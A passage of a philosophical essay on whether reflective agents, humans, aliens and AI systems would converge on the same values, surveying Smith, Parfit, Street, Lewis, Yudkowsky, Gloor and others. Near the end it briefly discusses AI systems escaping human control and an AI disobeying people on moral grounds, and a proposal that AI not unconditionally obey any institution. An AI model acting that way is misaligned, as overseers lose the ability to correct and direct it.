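5. So ideal reasoners would share their desires, and some things really are desirable.

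A fully rational agent, in this sense, has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. She deliberates correctly, imagines her options vividly, and has desires that form a coherent whole. None of these conditions specifies what she must want, so it would be a substantial discovery if all such agents wanted the same things. Smith also needed the convergence to be necessary. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, that would be an accident of who exists, and people in another possible world might all want something else.

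The fourth step is the optimistic one. Smith originally defended it by pointing out that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped resolve entrenched disputes in the past. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that anyone could reach by reasoning.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that past consensus had many other causes. People accepted arguments that rested on factual errors, or the losers were in no position to object. Often the two sides already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because the arguments were good. Smith also endorsed Derek Parfit's remark that non-religious ethics is so young that we can't yet predict whether everyone will come to agree, as people do in mathematics.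 Sobel notes that this weakens the historical argument, since so much earlier agreement relied on religious authority.

In Smith's sense, people can share a desire even when they want incompatible outcomes. If you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, we share a desire, because each of us wants "that I get the larger slice". Perfect egoists would therefore have converged, even if they fought each other over resources. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (Howard 2024) examines an apparent tension of this kind between Smith's convergence claim and his acceptance that parents have special reasons to care for their own children. The donor who wants to trust later generations needs them to agree about which futures are better, and Smith's convergence wouldn't guarantee that.

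Tastes raise a further difficulty, since nobody expects reflection to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith allowed for this by treating a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that he would have reason to visit the wine bar if he preferred wine. But some preferences don't work like tastes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach and is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, but he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy cruelty. People also hold personal ideals, such as always dressing well, without thinking that others are irrational for lacking them. Sobel argues that full convergence would require reflection to eliminate such ideals, and it is hard to see why it would.

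Smith's claim requires unanimity, so a single holdout would defeat it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* returns to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who recognises no requirement not to harm people outside his organisation. If such a man could be fully rational, Smith would have to doubt that there are any moral facts. Sobel argues that Smith's view has an even stranger consequence, which is that you would have no reason even to avoid pain if fully rational agents failed to converge.

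The objection that changed Smith's mind concerns two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each considers the other's premises carefully but rejects them on grounds he finds satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To decide which of them, if either, is the ideal reasoner, we can't look for the one whose premises lead to what is truly desirable, because on Smith's theory what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would agree on. In 1994 Smith said that reasoners who go wrong are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now concedes that he couldn't identify either fault without first assuming where ideal reasoners end up.

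Smith has since tried to derive a smaller convergence from what it is to be an agent. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts, and he thinks we can similarly rank agents by how well they exercise their capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. An ideal agent reliably does what she has reason to do. She may fail if she later wants something that conflicts with what she wants now, or if other agents get in her way. According to Smith, her success is most secure if every ideal agent wants all agents to have these capacities and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. All possible ideal agents would then share the desires to help and not to interfere, and could otherwise want anything. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) presents the result as two moral principles that have to be weighed against each other, one similar to a deontological principle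 and the other to a consequentialist one.

If this argument worked, the result would be remarkable, since it would apply to aliens as much as to us. But Smith admits that the argument leaves the content and weight of the two principles extremely vague. Two civilisations could both help and refrain from interfering, and still fill their galaxies with quite different things. The argument may also give very powerful agents little reason to follow the principles, since an agent who can dominate everyone else doesn't need their goodwill. Smith would say that such an agent's success is fragile, because she would fail in nearby possible worlds where she had less power, but she might not care if her power is secure in the actual world.

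### Parfit's two convergence claims

Singer and Scanlon reach rival theories, but Parfit thought such theories were less opposed than they look. In *On What Matters* he argued that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He began with a Kantian test, on which everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.

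1. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
2. Nobody has personal reasons that decisively outweigh these.
3. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose.
4. So the Kantian test selects the principles that would make things go best, as rule consequentialists recommend.

Parfit added that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, which is the test that contractualists such as Scanlon apply.

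The second premise looks doubtful for someone who would die, or lose a child, if everyone followed the best principles. Parfit replied that she would have sufficient reason to save herself or her child, but also sufficient reason to accept the loss if the principles would make things go much better for others. His argument requires only that she could rationally accept the loss.

Even if the three theories agree about which acts are wrong, they disagree about why. Baumann compares them to scientific theories that fit exactly the same evidence but offer incompatible explanations. Philosophers have traditionally used such cases to argue against realism, so he thinks Parfit's findings may support anti-realism.

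A more serious limitation for anyone interested in the far future is that Parfit's argument assumes some view about which outcomes are best. A hedonist and a person who values knowledge for its own sake could both accept his combined theory and still choose different principles, because they rank the outcomes differently. The argument might lead people who disagree about promises and rights to agree on them without bringing them closer to agreeing on what a good future would contain.

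Parfit's other convergence claim is about people rather than theories. He believed that our normative beliefs would be similar if we all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. But it is hard to decide what counts as a distorting influence. If we count anything that leads people away from the truth, the claim becomes almost trivial. If we use a neutral definition, such as bias or wishful thinking, then Singer and Scanlon look like counterexamples. Parfit could answer that no real philosopher has come close to ideal conditions. That is true and leaves agreement possible, but it isn't evidence that people would agree under those conditions.

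### What a far more intelligent mind would want

Some realists find evidence in a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. His preference seems irrational even though he knows that the agony will hurt just as much when it comes and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar.

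These realists argue that if some goals are irrational in themselves, a mind far more intelligent than ours would recognise them and, being rational, change its goals. It would see that days of the week don't matter, that pleasure is worth pursuing, and that making as many paperclips as possible isn't. They add that any mind capable of ambitious plans must understand mathematics and logic, which also concern truths that nobody can observe, and that it would be odd for such a mind to grasp all of these truths and miss only the moral ones.

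The standard objection to convergence among all reflective agents is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays lacks no information and has made no error in calculation. If something is wrong with him, it is that he fails to care about something he has reason to care about, and more intelligence might only make him better at scheduling painful operations for Tuesdays. Comparing ethics to mathematics isn't entirely reassuring either, because someone who accepts a false mathematical claim can often discover the mistake by deriving a contradiction, while a mind that wants paperclips and plans consistently to get them may never run into one.

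Realists can reply that reasoning involves more than avoiding contradictions. On their view, we reject indifference to pain on future Tuesdays because we see directly that it is silly, not because it is inconsistent, and a better mind might see many more such things. They can also point out that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. Very few brilliant biologists deny evolution, though one could. Similarly, a brilliant mind could want only paperclips even if most brilliant minds wanted something better.

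The second reply is fair, since broad convergence requires only that most reflective agents agree. But the realist still needs a reason to expect that intelligence will usually come with good judgement about goals. If we define a reflective agent as one who responds correctly to moral reasons, convergence follows from the definition, but we then have no idea how many intelligent beings are reflective agents.

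### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Humans are our only example of intelligent minds forming moral beliefs, and Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that our evolutionary history should worry realists. Natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Most of us think that we have reason to survive, to look after our children before strangers, and to repay those who help us. Creatures with the opposite values would have endangered themselves, attacked their young, and left few descendants.

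Street thinks this influence was mostly indirect. Selection gave our ancestors basic urges, such as a pull towards protecting their offspring, and these urges later shaped the judgements people put into words. If these urges had been different, our considered values would have been different too. If we had evolved like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and women might not hold it against them. If we had evolved like social insects, we might regard our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community.

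Realists then have to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth, and Street argues that neither answer works.

Street argues that if realists deny any relation between evolution's influence on our values and independent truths about value, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the course. Reflection can't correct the error, she argues, because we can only test some values against others, and evolution has shaped them all.

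Moral realists could say that natural selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Parfit suggested that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, much as it selected cheetahs for speed. Street answers that biologists have a simpler explanation. On her account, the belief that we should repay help led our ancestors to cooperate and so leave more descendants, whether or not the belief was true. It worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

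Street was arguing against realism, but her claim about reflection also applies to convergence. If reflection can only test values against one another, intelligent lions and intelligent insects could each reflect flawlessly and end up with improved versions of quite different outlooks. The unsigned draft similarly argues that bees, lobsters and tigers have different preferences from ours, but the preferences of all four species are close together compared with everything a mind could want. It would be lucky if the correct values lay near ours. Evolved species might still converge on a few values, such as concern for offspring, because they faced similar pressures, but on Street's account this convergence would have nothing to do with accuracy.

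The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses a common realist response to Street's argument, which is that if it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Yet it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe about the age of the Earth depends on our attitudes. If this response succeeds, Street's argument must contain an error somewhere and would not refute realism, but we would still need to explain how lions and insects could reach the same moral beliefs.

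Another reply is that evolution gave us general reasoning abilities, which we now use for things our ancestors didn't need, such as number theory. Moral insight could be a by-product of the same abilities. This may be right, but Street would ask what premises the reasoning starts from. If they all come from our inherited values, our conclusions still depend on our origins, however well we reason. Realists need some way of learning about value that doesn't start from evolved desires.

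### Experiences that reveal their own value

Conscious experience might provide one. Someone who touches a hot stove seems to learn from the pain itself that it is bad, rather than infer this from her other values. The unsigned draft bases an argument for convergence on this idea, which we can set out in four premises.

1. Some experiences are good in themselves.
2. Anyone who has such an experience can see that it is good.
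3. Anyone who sees this, and wants to do what is right, will want there to be more of it.
4. Future people will want to do what is right and will try a wide range of experiences.

If all four are true, minds with very different histories should reach the same values. A lion and an insect would not need to agree on anything in advance, because each could learn what is good by experiencing it. The draft's author calls the view behind this argument a personal favourite but admits to being "almost certainly wrong" about both metaethics and normative ethics.

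Street rejects the realist account of pain, and part of the dispute is over what counts as pain. If the urge to make the sensation stop is part of what makes it pain, then its badness seems to depend on an attitude of the sufferer. If the urge isn't part of it, evolution can explain why we dislike the sensation without assuming that it is bad. Realists can answer that they meant only that value is independent of our judgements, not of raw feelings of liking and disliking. Whether that view counts as realism is less important here than whether every creature that felt pain would draw the same conclusion from it.

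They might not, because the third premise generalises from one's own experience to everyone's. A person could learn that pain is bad and conclude only that she should avoid being in pain. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether such selfishness would be good enough. If total welfare is what matters, and people can recognise the best experiences by having them, then selfish people might produce a great deal of value by each pursuing their own enjoyment. But the best experiences may be available only to minds quite unlike ours, just as a bat couldn't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Selfish people would have no motive to create such minds. They might instead create useful digital servants whose lives were bad.

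The fourth premise is demanding too. Suppose some unusual state of matter supports experiences a hundred times better than any other. A civilisation that never tried it could devote all its resources to the best experiences it knew and still achieve only about 1% of what was possible. An AI system without consciousness would be in a worse position, since it would have no experiences to learn from and would have to rely on others' reports.

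Despite these problems, this seems the most promising argument for broad convergence, because it identifies something that could influence minds whatever they valued at the start. Confidence in it should depend mainly on the first two premises, which are among the most disputed claims in philosophy.

### Whether people would act on the truth

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and reflective people come to believe the correct moral view, they may not act on it. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, it may be far from what people want. Forethought's essay suggests that it would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. Realism would then make people more likely to come to share the same moral beliefs, but less likely to act on them.

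The problem depends on whether moral beliefs motivate by their nature, as internalists hold and externalists deny. The draft concludes that we shouldn't expect convergence if externalism is true, because externalists accept that nothing moves people towards the true moral view. This overstates the externalist view, which denies only that moral beliefs necessarily motivate. Many people may want to do what is right because their parents raised them to, and they might follow even a surprising moral discovery. So externalism makes motivation uncertain among humans. It is a greater threat to broad convergence, since aliens and AI systems might lack the desire to do what is right altogether.

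Smith defended a version of internalism on which anyone who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Copp (1997) argues in *Belief, reason, and motivation* that this defence fails. Smith also argued that moral requirements give every rational agent a reason to act, because we expect people to do what morality requires of them. Noordhof (1999) disputes this argument in *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements*. One problem may be that "expect" can mean either predict or demand. A teacher can demand that everyone hand in homework on Monday while predicting that half the class won't.

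Even if internalism is true, people might avoid learning what is right, as some avoid lectures on charity. But a moral truth too alien to guess in advance is harder to avoid. To guard against such a truth, people would have to refuse open-ended moral reflection, or at least refuse to act on the results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think many people would do this. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. People might use AI advisers in the same way, and forbid them to question a religion or a commitment to the environment. Similarly, if you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that after countless years of reflection you would no longer think your partner deserved special treatment, you would probably buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that many people would find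 their own idealised selves undesirably alien.

Your idealised self might not be able to persuade you of its views, because an argument that would convince you after a million years of thought may not convince you today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

The comparison also suggests that people might change gradually. The priest would have been baffled by concern for online privacy, but his distant descendants share it, and no generation in between had to accept the whole idea at once. Similarly, someone who would reject the values she would hold in a million years might accept a small revision this year and another next year. Refusing advice from a distant idealised self would then delay motivational convergence without preventing it. This works only if people have enough time and each revision is acceptable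 to the person making it. If a few people make permanent decisions early, while they still find the correct view repellent, gradual change will come too late.

The motivational problem gives us good reason to doubt that people would act on the truth, but it doesn't show that they almost certainly wouldn't. Suppose realism has a 50% chance of being true and, if it is, reflective people have a 60% chance of coming to believe the correct view. If the chance that they then act on it is 30%, the probability of accurate and motivated convergence by this route is 9%. If the chance is 90%, the probability is 27%. In the earlier example, if good conditions for reflection are certain, values work is worth about 5.4 times as much as survival work at 9% and about 1.9 times as much at 27%. Defending a probability of convergence like one in a billion would take far stronger arguments about motivation than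 these.

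## Philosophical arguments about convergence only among similar people

Even if nothing about value itself leads every reasoning mind to the same view, humans might still come to agree because they start with so much in common. Almost everyone dislikes pain, gets bored, loves particular people and resents cheats. The donor who funds pandemic defences needs only the people who live after her, not aliens, to share her idealised values.

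### Who "we" are

The philosopher David Lewis made this idea precise in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. To find out whether a hermit's life is a value, we would have to imagine living it day after day.

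Whether something counts as a value on Lewis's theory depends on who "we" are. If the word covered every possible reasoner, nothing would count as a value without broad convergence. Lewis took it to cover the speaker and people relevantly like the speaker, which excludes an intelligent lion who approved of killing other males' cubs. He didn't predict that the people in this group would converge. Defining the group more narrowly makes agreement easier, but if it includes only those who would end up agreeing with the speaker, they converge by definition, and their convergence is no evidence of what the speaker's neighbours would want. According to notes in *Should we expect moral convergence?*, Lewis thought it desirable to avoid relativism but left open whether his theory could.

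The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to put something similar into practice. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed. For example, if almost everyone would want to end malaria but people would disagree about whether to merge their minds, the AI would end malaria but would not merge anyone's minds.

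This proposal can work without full convergence, since the AI acts only where people agree. But if few possible futures are mostly great, reaching one may depend on the questions people disagree about, which the AI would leave open.

Yudkowsky also argued, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. In his best-known example, a mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Anyone who accepts this argument and also expects human wishes to cohere holds the middle position, that humans would converge with one another but most other minds would not arrive at the same values.

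The two claims are in tension, because if a small change in values can ruin a future, the small differences between two humans might ruin it too. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that a missing value does more damage than a weak one, and that although humans differ in how strongly they feel boredom, hardly anyone lacks it completely. This reply is plausible for boredom but less plausible for disputes about creating new happy people, since some humans think doing so is a great good and others think it isn't good at all.

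### A wide basin

Defenders of human convergence often compare moral reflection to water running downhill. Rain that falls on opposite sides of a valley runs into the same lake. Similarly, reflection might lead people from a wide range of starting views to one set of idealised values, and all humans might start within that range.

Some everyday experience supports this picture. People who change their minds after long thought can often explain why in terms their earlier selves would have accepted. When intelligent people have studied a question for longer than we have, we expect to move towards their views more than we expect them to move towards ours. If you had to entrust the universe to a stranger, you might care less about her current opinions than about whether she would work hard to find out what was right.

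But we have mostly observed reflection among people who already share assumptions and methods and have social reasons to agree. We trust reflection less when the person reflecting comes from a very distant culture, and the past thinkers we know best belong to traditions that overlap with our own.

### Two hedonists with a galaxy

Forethought tests the idea of a shared destination with two people who have already converged further than most philosophers ever will. Both accept classical utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They would agree about how to spend most of a hospital's budget. To agree about a galaxy, they would also have to settle several further questions:

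1. What exactly is happiness?
2. Which sizes and types of brain, or other physical structure, produce it most efficiently?
3. Which experiences are best, including those that nobody has ever had?

Suppose one of them thinks only the intensity of pleasure matters. He would fill the galaxy with tiny minds in constant bliss. The other thinks the best happiness needs memory and understanding, so she would create minds that each need a thousand times as much matter. If he considers one of her minds no happier than one of his, he will think her galaxy wastes 99.9% of its potential. She may think his contains almost nothing of value.

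Better science could settle the second question once they agreed on what to produce, but it couldn't settle the third if there is no fact about which experience is better. Forethought grants that antirealists can appeal to shared human preferences, but compares expecting agreement on that basis to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Those preferences evolved in creatures that had never had most of the experiences in question.

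Most people aren't classical utilitarians, so they have more questions to agree on. Does anything besides welfare matter, such as natural beauty? How much welfare is it worth? If extra amounts of some good matter less and less, exactly how quickly does their value decline? If two people face 50 independent questions like these and have a 95% chance of agreeing on each, they have only about an 8% chance of agreeing on all 50. At 99% per question, the chance rises to about 61%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a single trait, such as a liking for simple theories, could settle many of the answers.

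Current agreement is weak evidence on these questions because people now agree mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied preferences will both pay for clinics, since sick people tend to be unhappy and frustrated. Forethought points out that this agreement breaks down once everyone is healthy and rich. A life optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy. The two could agree on improvements for centuries and then face a choice in which each person's preferred option rules out what the other most wants.

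New knowledge can also break up a concept that people thought they shared. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a range of outcomes when people reformulate their values in new terms. At one extreme, very similar values end up far apart because small details of the reformulation matter. At the other, distant values end up close together because they turn out to refer to aspects of the same thing. Suppose two friends both value the survival of persons, and then it becomes possible to copy minds. One decides that a person survives if her memories do, and the other that she survives only if her original brain does. They never disagreed before because a person's memories and her brain had always survived together.

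### Choosing how to reflect

People may also choose different ways to revise their values. Suppose two mothers each believe that every child matters equally and that they should save their own child first. One resolves the conflict by giving up her partiality. The other trusts her intuition and accepts a less tidy moral theory. They differ in how much weight they give to consistency and simplicity, though neither has misunderstood anything. Reflective people can also differ over which arguments to count as persuasive and how far they are willing to move from their original views.

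Forethought argues that subjectivists who say there is one correct way to reflect give up what made subjectivism attractive, since anyone who doubts that there are objectively correct values has similar reasons to doubt that there is an objectively correct way of idealising them. Subjectivists can still point to some procedural preferences that almost everyone shares, such as not wanting false beliefs about the world to determine their final values. But these preferences rule out only some procedures, and the mothers would still disagree.

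David Sobel raised a different problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To judge which life is best for you, your idealised self would apparently have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel gives the example of an Amish life, which is partly shaped by not knowing the alternatives, so someone who already knew them couldn't experience it in that way. If your idealised self experiences the lives one after another, the order may change what each is like. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would then have to remember them all at once to compare them, and it is unclear whether she could do so without distortion. The problem arises even for one person with a single starting point, so a shared human nature wouldn't solve it.

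Lukas Gloor lists many further choices in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. A person who reflects alone for years may become lonely, but if she brings friends, her sympathy for them may pull her towards their values. Removing competition for status might make her more careful or let her drift into extreme values she could never live by. If the outside world is paused while she reflects, there are no factory farms to close or poor people to help, so she may be less likely to build her identity around an urgent cause than in ordinary life.

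She has to make these choices before she has done the reflection that was meant to guide her. Gloor argues that if she can trust her judgement about how to set up thousands of simulations, she may be equally entitled to trust some of her moral convictions, which concern more familiar matters. She gains nothing from reflection if she won't revise any of her convictions, but she can't finish reflecting if she never forms any. Gloor finds no balance that is right for everyone, so two people with identical values today could reasonably choose different strategies and end up with different values.

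Gloor's own past changes of mind seem to him to have followed stable intuitions, so he doesn't conclude that reflection is aimless. He thinks values can be more or less under-defined. If a person could repeat her reflection many times, she might condemn torture every time but favour creating as many happy people as possible only half the time. Her values could then converge with a stranger's on torture but not on creating happy people.

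In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what authority such runs would have when their results differ. You can't settle this by asking your idealised self which procedure is best, because different procedures produce different idealised selves. Your present attitudes may not determine which is best either. Carlsmith suggests that at some point you may have to decide what to value, rather than discover what you already value. If he is right, agreement among humans would depend partly on whether they made the same free decisions, and similar brains would not ensure that they did.

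### What a random walk does to family resemblance

A shared starting point may achieve little by itself, as adding an alien to the random-walk model shows. Two humans start at the origin of a plane, and an alien starts at distance *D*. All three then wander independently, with variance *t* in each coordinate. The average squared distance is then 4*t* between the two humans and *D*² + 4*t* between either human and the alien.

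If *D* is 100 and *t* is 1, the alien is typically about 50 times as far from each human as the humans are from each other. If *t* is a million, the alien is only about 0.1% further from each human than the humans are from each other. By then the humans' common origin hardly matters, and the middle position has become one of almost no convergence.

Advanced technology could cause larger changes in people's values. Forethought expects that some people would stay biological while others uploaded their minds and rewrote them, and that they would rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a reader argues from possibilities like these that future humans will be very different from us, and that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. It is reasonable to think future humans will be very different, but expecting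 a neutral future also requires assuming that unfamiliar values would do as much good as harm.

But the model leaves out conversation between people. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the group's average view before each random step, the typical gap between two people on a single moral question settles at about 3.2 times the size of a typical step. Without this movement towards the average, the gap after 10,000 steps would be about 141 times the step size. The group can still drift whenever something influences everyone at once, so its views might end up far from those of aliens who never joined the conversation.

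This would be convergence among like-minded people with no universal truth behind it, and it fits Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up farther together". It is harder to say whether it would be accurate. A subjectivist who wants to reflect with others can accept the values the group reaches, but one who wants to reflect alone may see them as conformity. If the group would have reached different values in a second run of human history, then humanity's values are under-defined, as Gloor thinks a person's can be.

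### Is human-only convergence the least likely?

MacAskill and Moorhouse rank the humans-only scenario as the least likely of their three for roughly these reasons.

1. A mostly-great future is a very narrow target.
2. Shared human preferences are too imprecise to bring different people's reflection to the same narrow target.
3. So if humans do converge on it, something about the world is probably drawing them there.
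4. Whatever draws humans there would probably draw many aliens and AI systems too.

The argument is about how far convergence would extend if it happened at all. Suppose you give a 40% chance to almost no convergence, 15% to convergence among humans only, and 45% to broad convergence. This implies a 60% chance that humans converge and, if they do, a 75% chance that many other beings converge with them. Anyone defending the view that only humans would converge has to explain why the 75% should be much lower.

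One explanation is that basins come in intermediate sizes. Imagine that human starting points lie within one unit of each other, while a typical alien starts a thousand units away. If basins are much narrower than one unit, humans don't converge with each other. If they are much wider than a thousand, even aliens converge with us. The middle position is right for the sizes in between. If we know only that the width is between a millionth of a unit and a million units, with each power of ten equally likely, the middle position has about a 3 in 12 chance of being right. If aliens start only ten units away, this falls to about 1 in 12. So the middle position covers a substantial range of possibilities if humans are far more similar to each other than to other minds, which they may well be, given their similar brains and bodies.

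Morality may also be only partly derivable. Imagine one society that ultimately wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Both would probably work out rules against theft, since a society full of thieves produces less of anything, but they would still want to use metal for different things. If evolution happened to give humans some shared ultimate ends, human reflection could combine universal rules with ends peculiar to our species. This reply denies the second premise, so it succeeds only if our shared ends are much more specific than the two hedonists suggest.

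Convergence might also depend on what kind of mind an agent has. If people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, a dog-like species that became intelligent could learn this too, but an AI system without consciousness could not. Convergence would then extend beyond humans but stop well short of all reflective agents, so neither "humans only" nor "broad" would describe it well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion is convincing for people who reflect separately and need to agree in great detail. It is less convincing if people reflect together, or if the target is wider than MacAskill and Moorhouse think. Even then, the group that agreed probably wouldn't consist of all humans and only humans. It might include AI systems that took part in the conversation and exclude humans who isolated themselves.

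### Would our descendants want what we would want?

One argument for preventing extinction relies on something close to human convergence. Our descendants will probably be better informed than we are, know more philosophy, and have more time to deliberate. They may understand other beings' experiences directly, through technology we lack. So, the argument goes, we would probably endorse their concern for others if we reflected as well as they had, and they would have far greater power to act on it.

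This supports the modest claim that our descendants would make better decisions than we would. It doesn't follow that the future they created would be good, since their decisions could be better than ours and still be bad.

People who think that intense suffering matters more than happiness have a particular reason to worry about convergence. Evolution would tend to remove any species whose members concluded that life wasn't worth the suffering it contained, and cultures that discouraged having children would tend to shrink. If these pressures have biased humans towards thinking that more life is better, our descendants could share the bias and agree with one another for that reason. More reflection might not correct the bias, as Street argued about evolved values in general. People who give special weight to suffering could be biased too, for instance because they find it hard to imagine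 very large amounts of happiness.

Our descendants' concern for others may also stop at beings who can't make demands. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would soon reduce the suffering humans cause would not have foreseen the growth of factory farming. Artificial minds could be even easier to ignore than chickens, because they may have no faces and make no sounds that move us.

Good intentions may not be enough either, if good things are harder to produce than bad ones. If value is complex, a good future needs knowledge, freedom, friendship and much else in combination, whereas intense pain seems to be bad by itself. Suppose future people spend 40 times as many resources on things we would consider good as on things we would consider bad. The future is still bad on balance if each unit spent on bad things does more than 40 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things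 does good. If they spend only 10 times as many resources on good things, the future is bad on balance once that multiple exceeds 10.

These objections mean that a donor can't infer that the future will be good just from her descendants being human and thoughtful. She also needs some reason to think that they won't all make the same mistake and that they will care about whoever is powerless at the time. The objections don't show that extinction would be better.

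### Who could safely hold power

How widely values would converge affects who could be trusted with the future, assuming they reflected well and acted on the results. If convergence were broad, a human dictator, a committee of AI systems and an intelligent species descended from raccoons might all do well. If only humans converged, the dictator might still do well, but the other two probably wouldn't. If there were almost no convergence, you couldn't fully trust even your closest friend, and perhaps not yourself in fifty years.

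With the illustrative figures above, a reflective human ruler has a 60% chance of reaching values like those you would reach, and an AI successor has at most 45%, so losing human control reduces the chance by at least a quarter. If you swap the figures for the middle position and broad convergence, the AI's chance falls to 15%, which is three quarters lower than the human ruler's 60%.

Even if most humans would converge, a dictator might not. People who seize absolute power are not a random sample of humanity, and may lack the sympathy or curiosity that would lead others to agree. A dictator can also guard his convictions against every argument, in the way Gloor describes. If 90% of people would have converged but the dictator is among the other 10%, the majority's agreement doesn't help.

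Convergence only within a narrower circle, such as a nation or a religion, can also make conflict more likely than broad convergence would, unless the groups find a way to compromise. Suppose ten groups each believe that only their own members would reach good values. Each then has a reason to seize power before the other nine do, even if all ten agree on every fact about how reflection works, and at most one of them can succeed.

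Whether AI successors would converge on good values depends largely on whether their starting points resemble ours. *Should we expect moral convergence?* argues that if general reasoning leads minds to the moral truth, we should expect artificial agents who replace us to reach it too. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* makes the weaker claim that we could get good outcomes from any agent with a good enough starting point and skill in moral reflection. It suggests either giving AI systems examples of what humans value or steering them towards the kind of intelligence that evolves in social species.

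According to the essay, trying to aim AI at the good, instead of at what humans want, might turn out very badly if it fails. The essay therefore also considers moral education as a backup. Developers would try to make AI systems follow human direction, but would also teach them to reflect, so that systems that escaped control might still work out what was right. The essay's main objection is that this education could make it harder to get AI to follow human direction, since an AI that cares about morality might disobey people on moral grounds.

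*Dialogue*, an exchange about whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", includes the thesis that leading language models now understand what it means to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. A natural abstraction is roughly a concept that many kinds of mind would form because it fits the structure of the world. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so one that behaves well may have found a universal concept or may have absorbed ours. It would be stronger evidence for the thesis if a model reached a moral conclusion contrary to most of its training text, and people came to endorse that conclusion after careful thought.

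A species that evolved after us would not inherit our culture, but if it lived in groups and raised its young, it could have something like our loyalty and sense of fairness. Nobody knows whether this would be enough, because nobody knows which features of human nature matter for convergence. *Should we expect moral convergence?* adds that under broad convergence, we should compare ourselves with a typical intelligent species rather than a perfect one. If human civilisation is going worse than we would expect from a typical species, our successors might have a better chance of reaching good values than we do.

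A donor who can't tell how far convergence extends could avoid choosing any of these rulers. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), an openly speculative essay, proposes that advanced AI should preserve the people, institutions and spare resources that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, and protect a minimum level of welfare for existing beings who matter morally. The AI would not serve a final account of the good or unconditionally obey a particular person or institution. This would preserve more starting points for reflection than any dictatorship, which helps if only some of them lead to good values. The AI's designers would still have to decide which institutions to protect and who matters morally before the reflection had taken place, like the person planning her own reflection.

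## Economic and evolutionary arguments about which values gain resources

People with good values could come to control the future even if they persuade nobody else to adopt those values. If they save more than others, or raise more children who hold the same values, their share of the world's resources will grow until they make most of the important decisions. For this reason, a donor who doubts that reflection would lead people to the same values might still trust later generations.

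### Selection for patience

Paul Christiano's 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?* argues against the common fear that competition will eventually remove empathy and leave only self-interest. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people, and her rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. She would claim territory just as he does and use it for happy people later, rather than spend everything on making people happy today. Both have the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, so competition needn't favour the selfish one. But it does favour both of them over people who care only about the near future.

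In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who care about the distant future save more, and may also have more children or seek more lasting political changes.
2. So their share of wealth, population and power grows, and preferences about the near term lose influence.
3. People's preferences about the distant future resemble their stated moral views, which would be fairly similar after reflection.
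4. So broadly good values will eventually control most resources.

Compound growth can make small differences in saving decisive. Suppose everyone earns a 5% annual return on wealth. A patient group that owns 1% of the world's wealth reinvests 80% of its return, so it gets 4% richer each year. Everyone else reinvests 40% and gets 2% richer. After *n* years, the ratio of patient to impatient wealth is

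(1/99) × (1.04/1.02)ⁿ.

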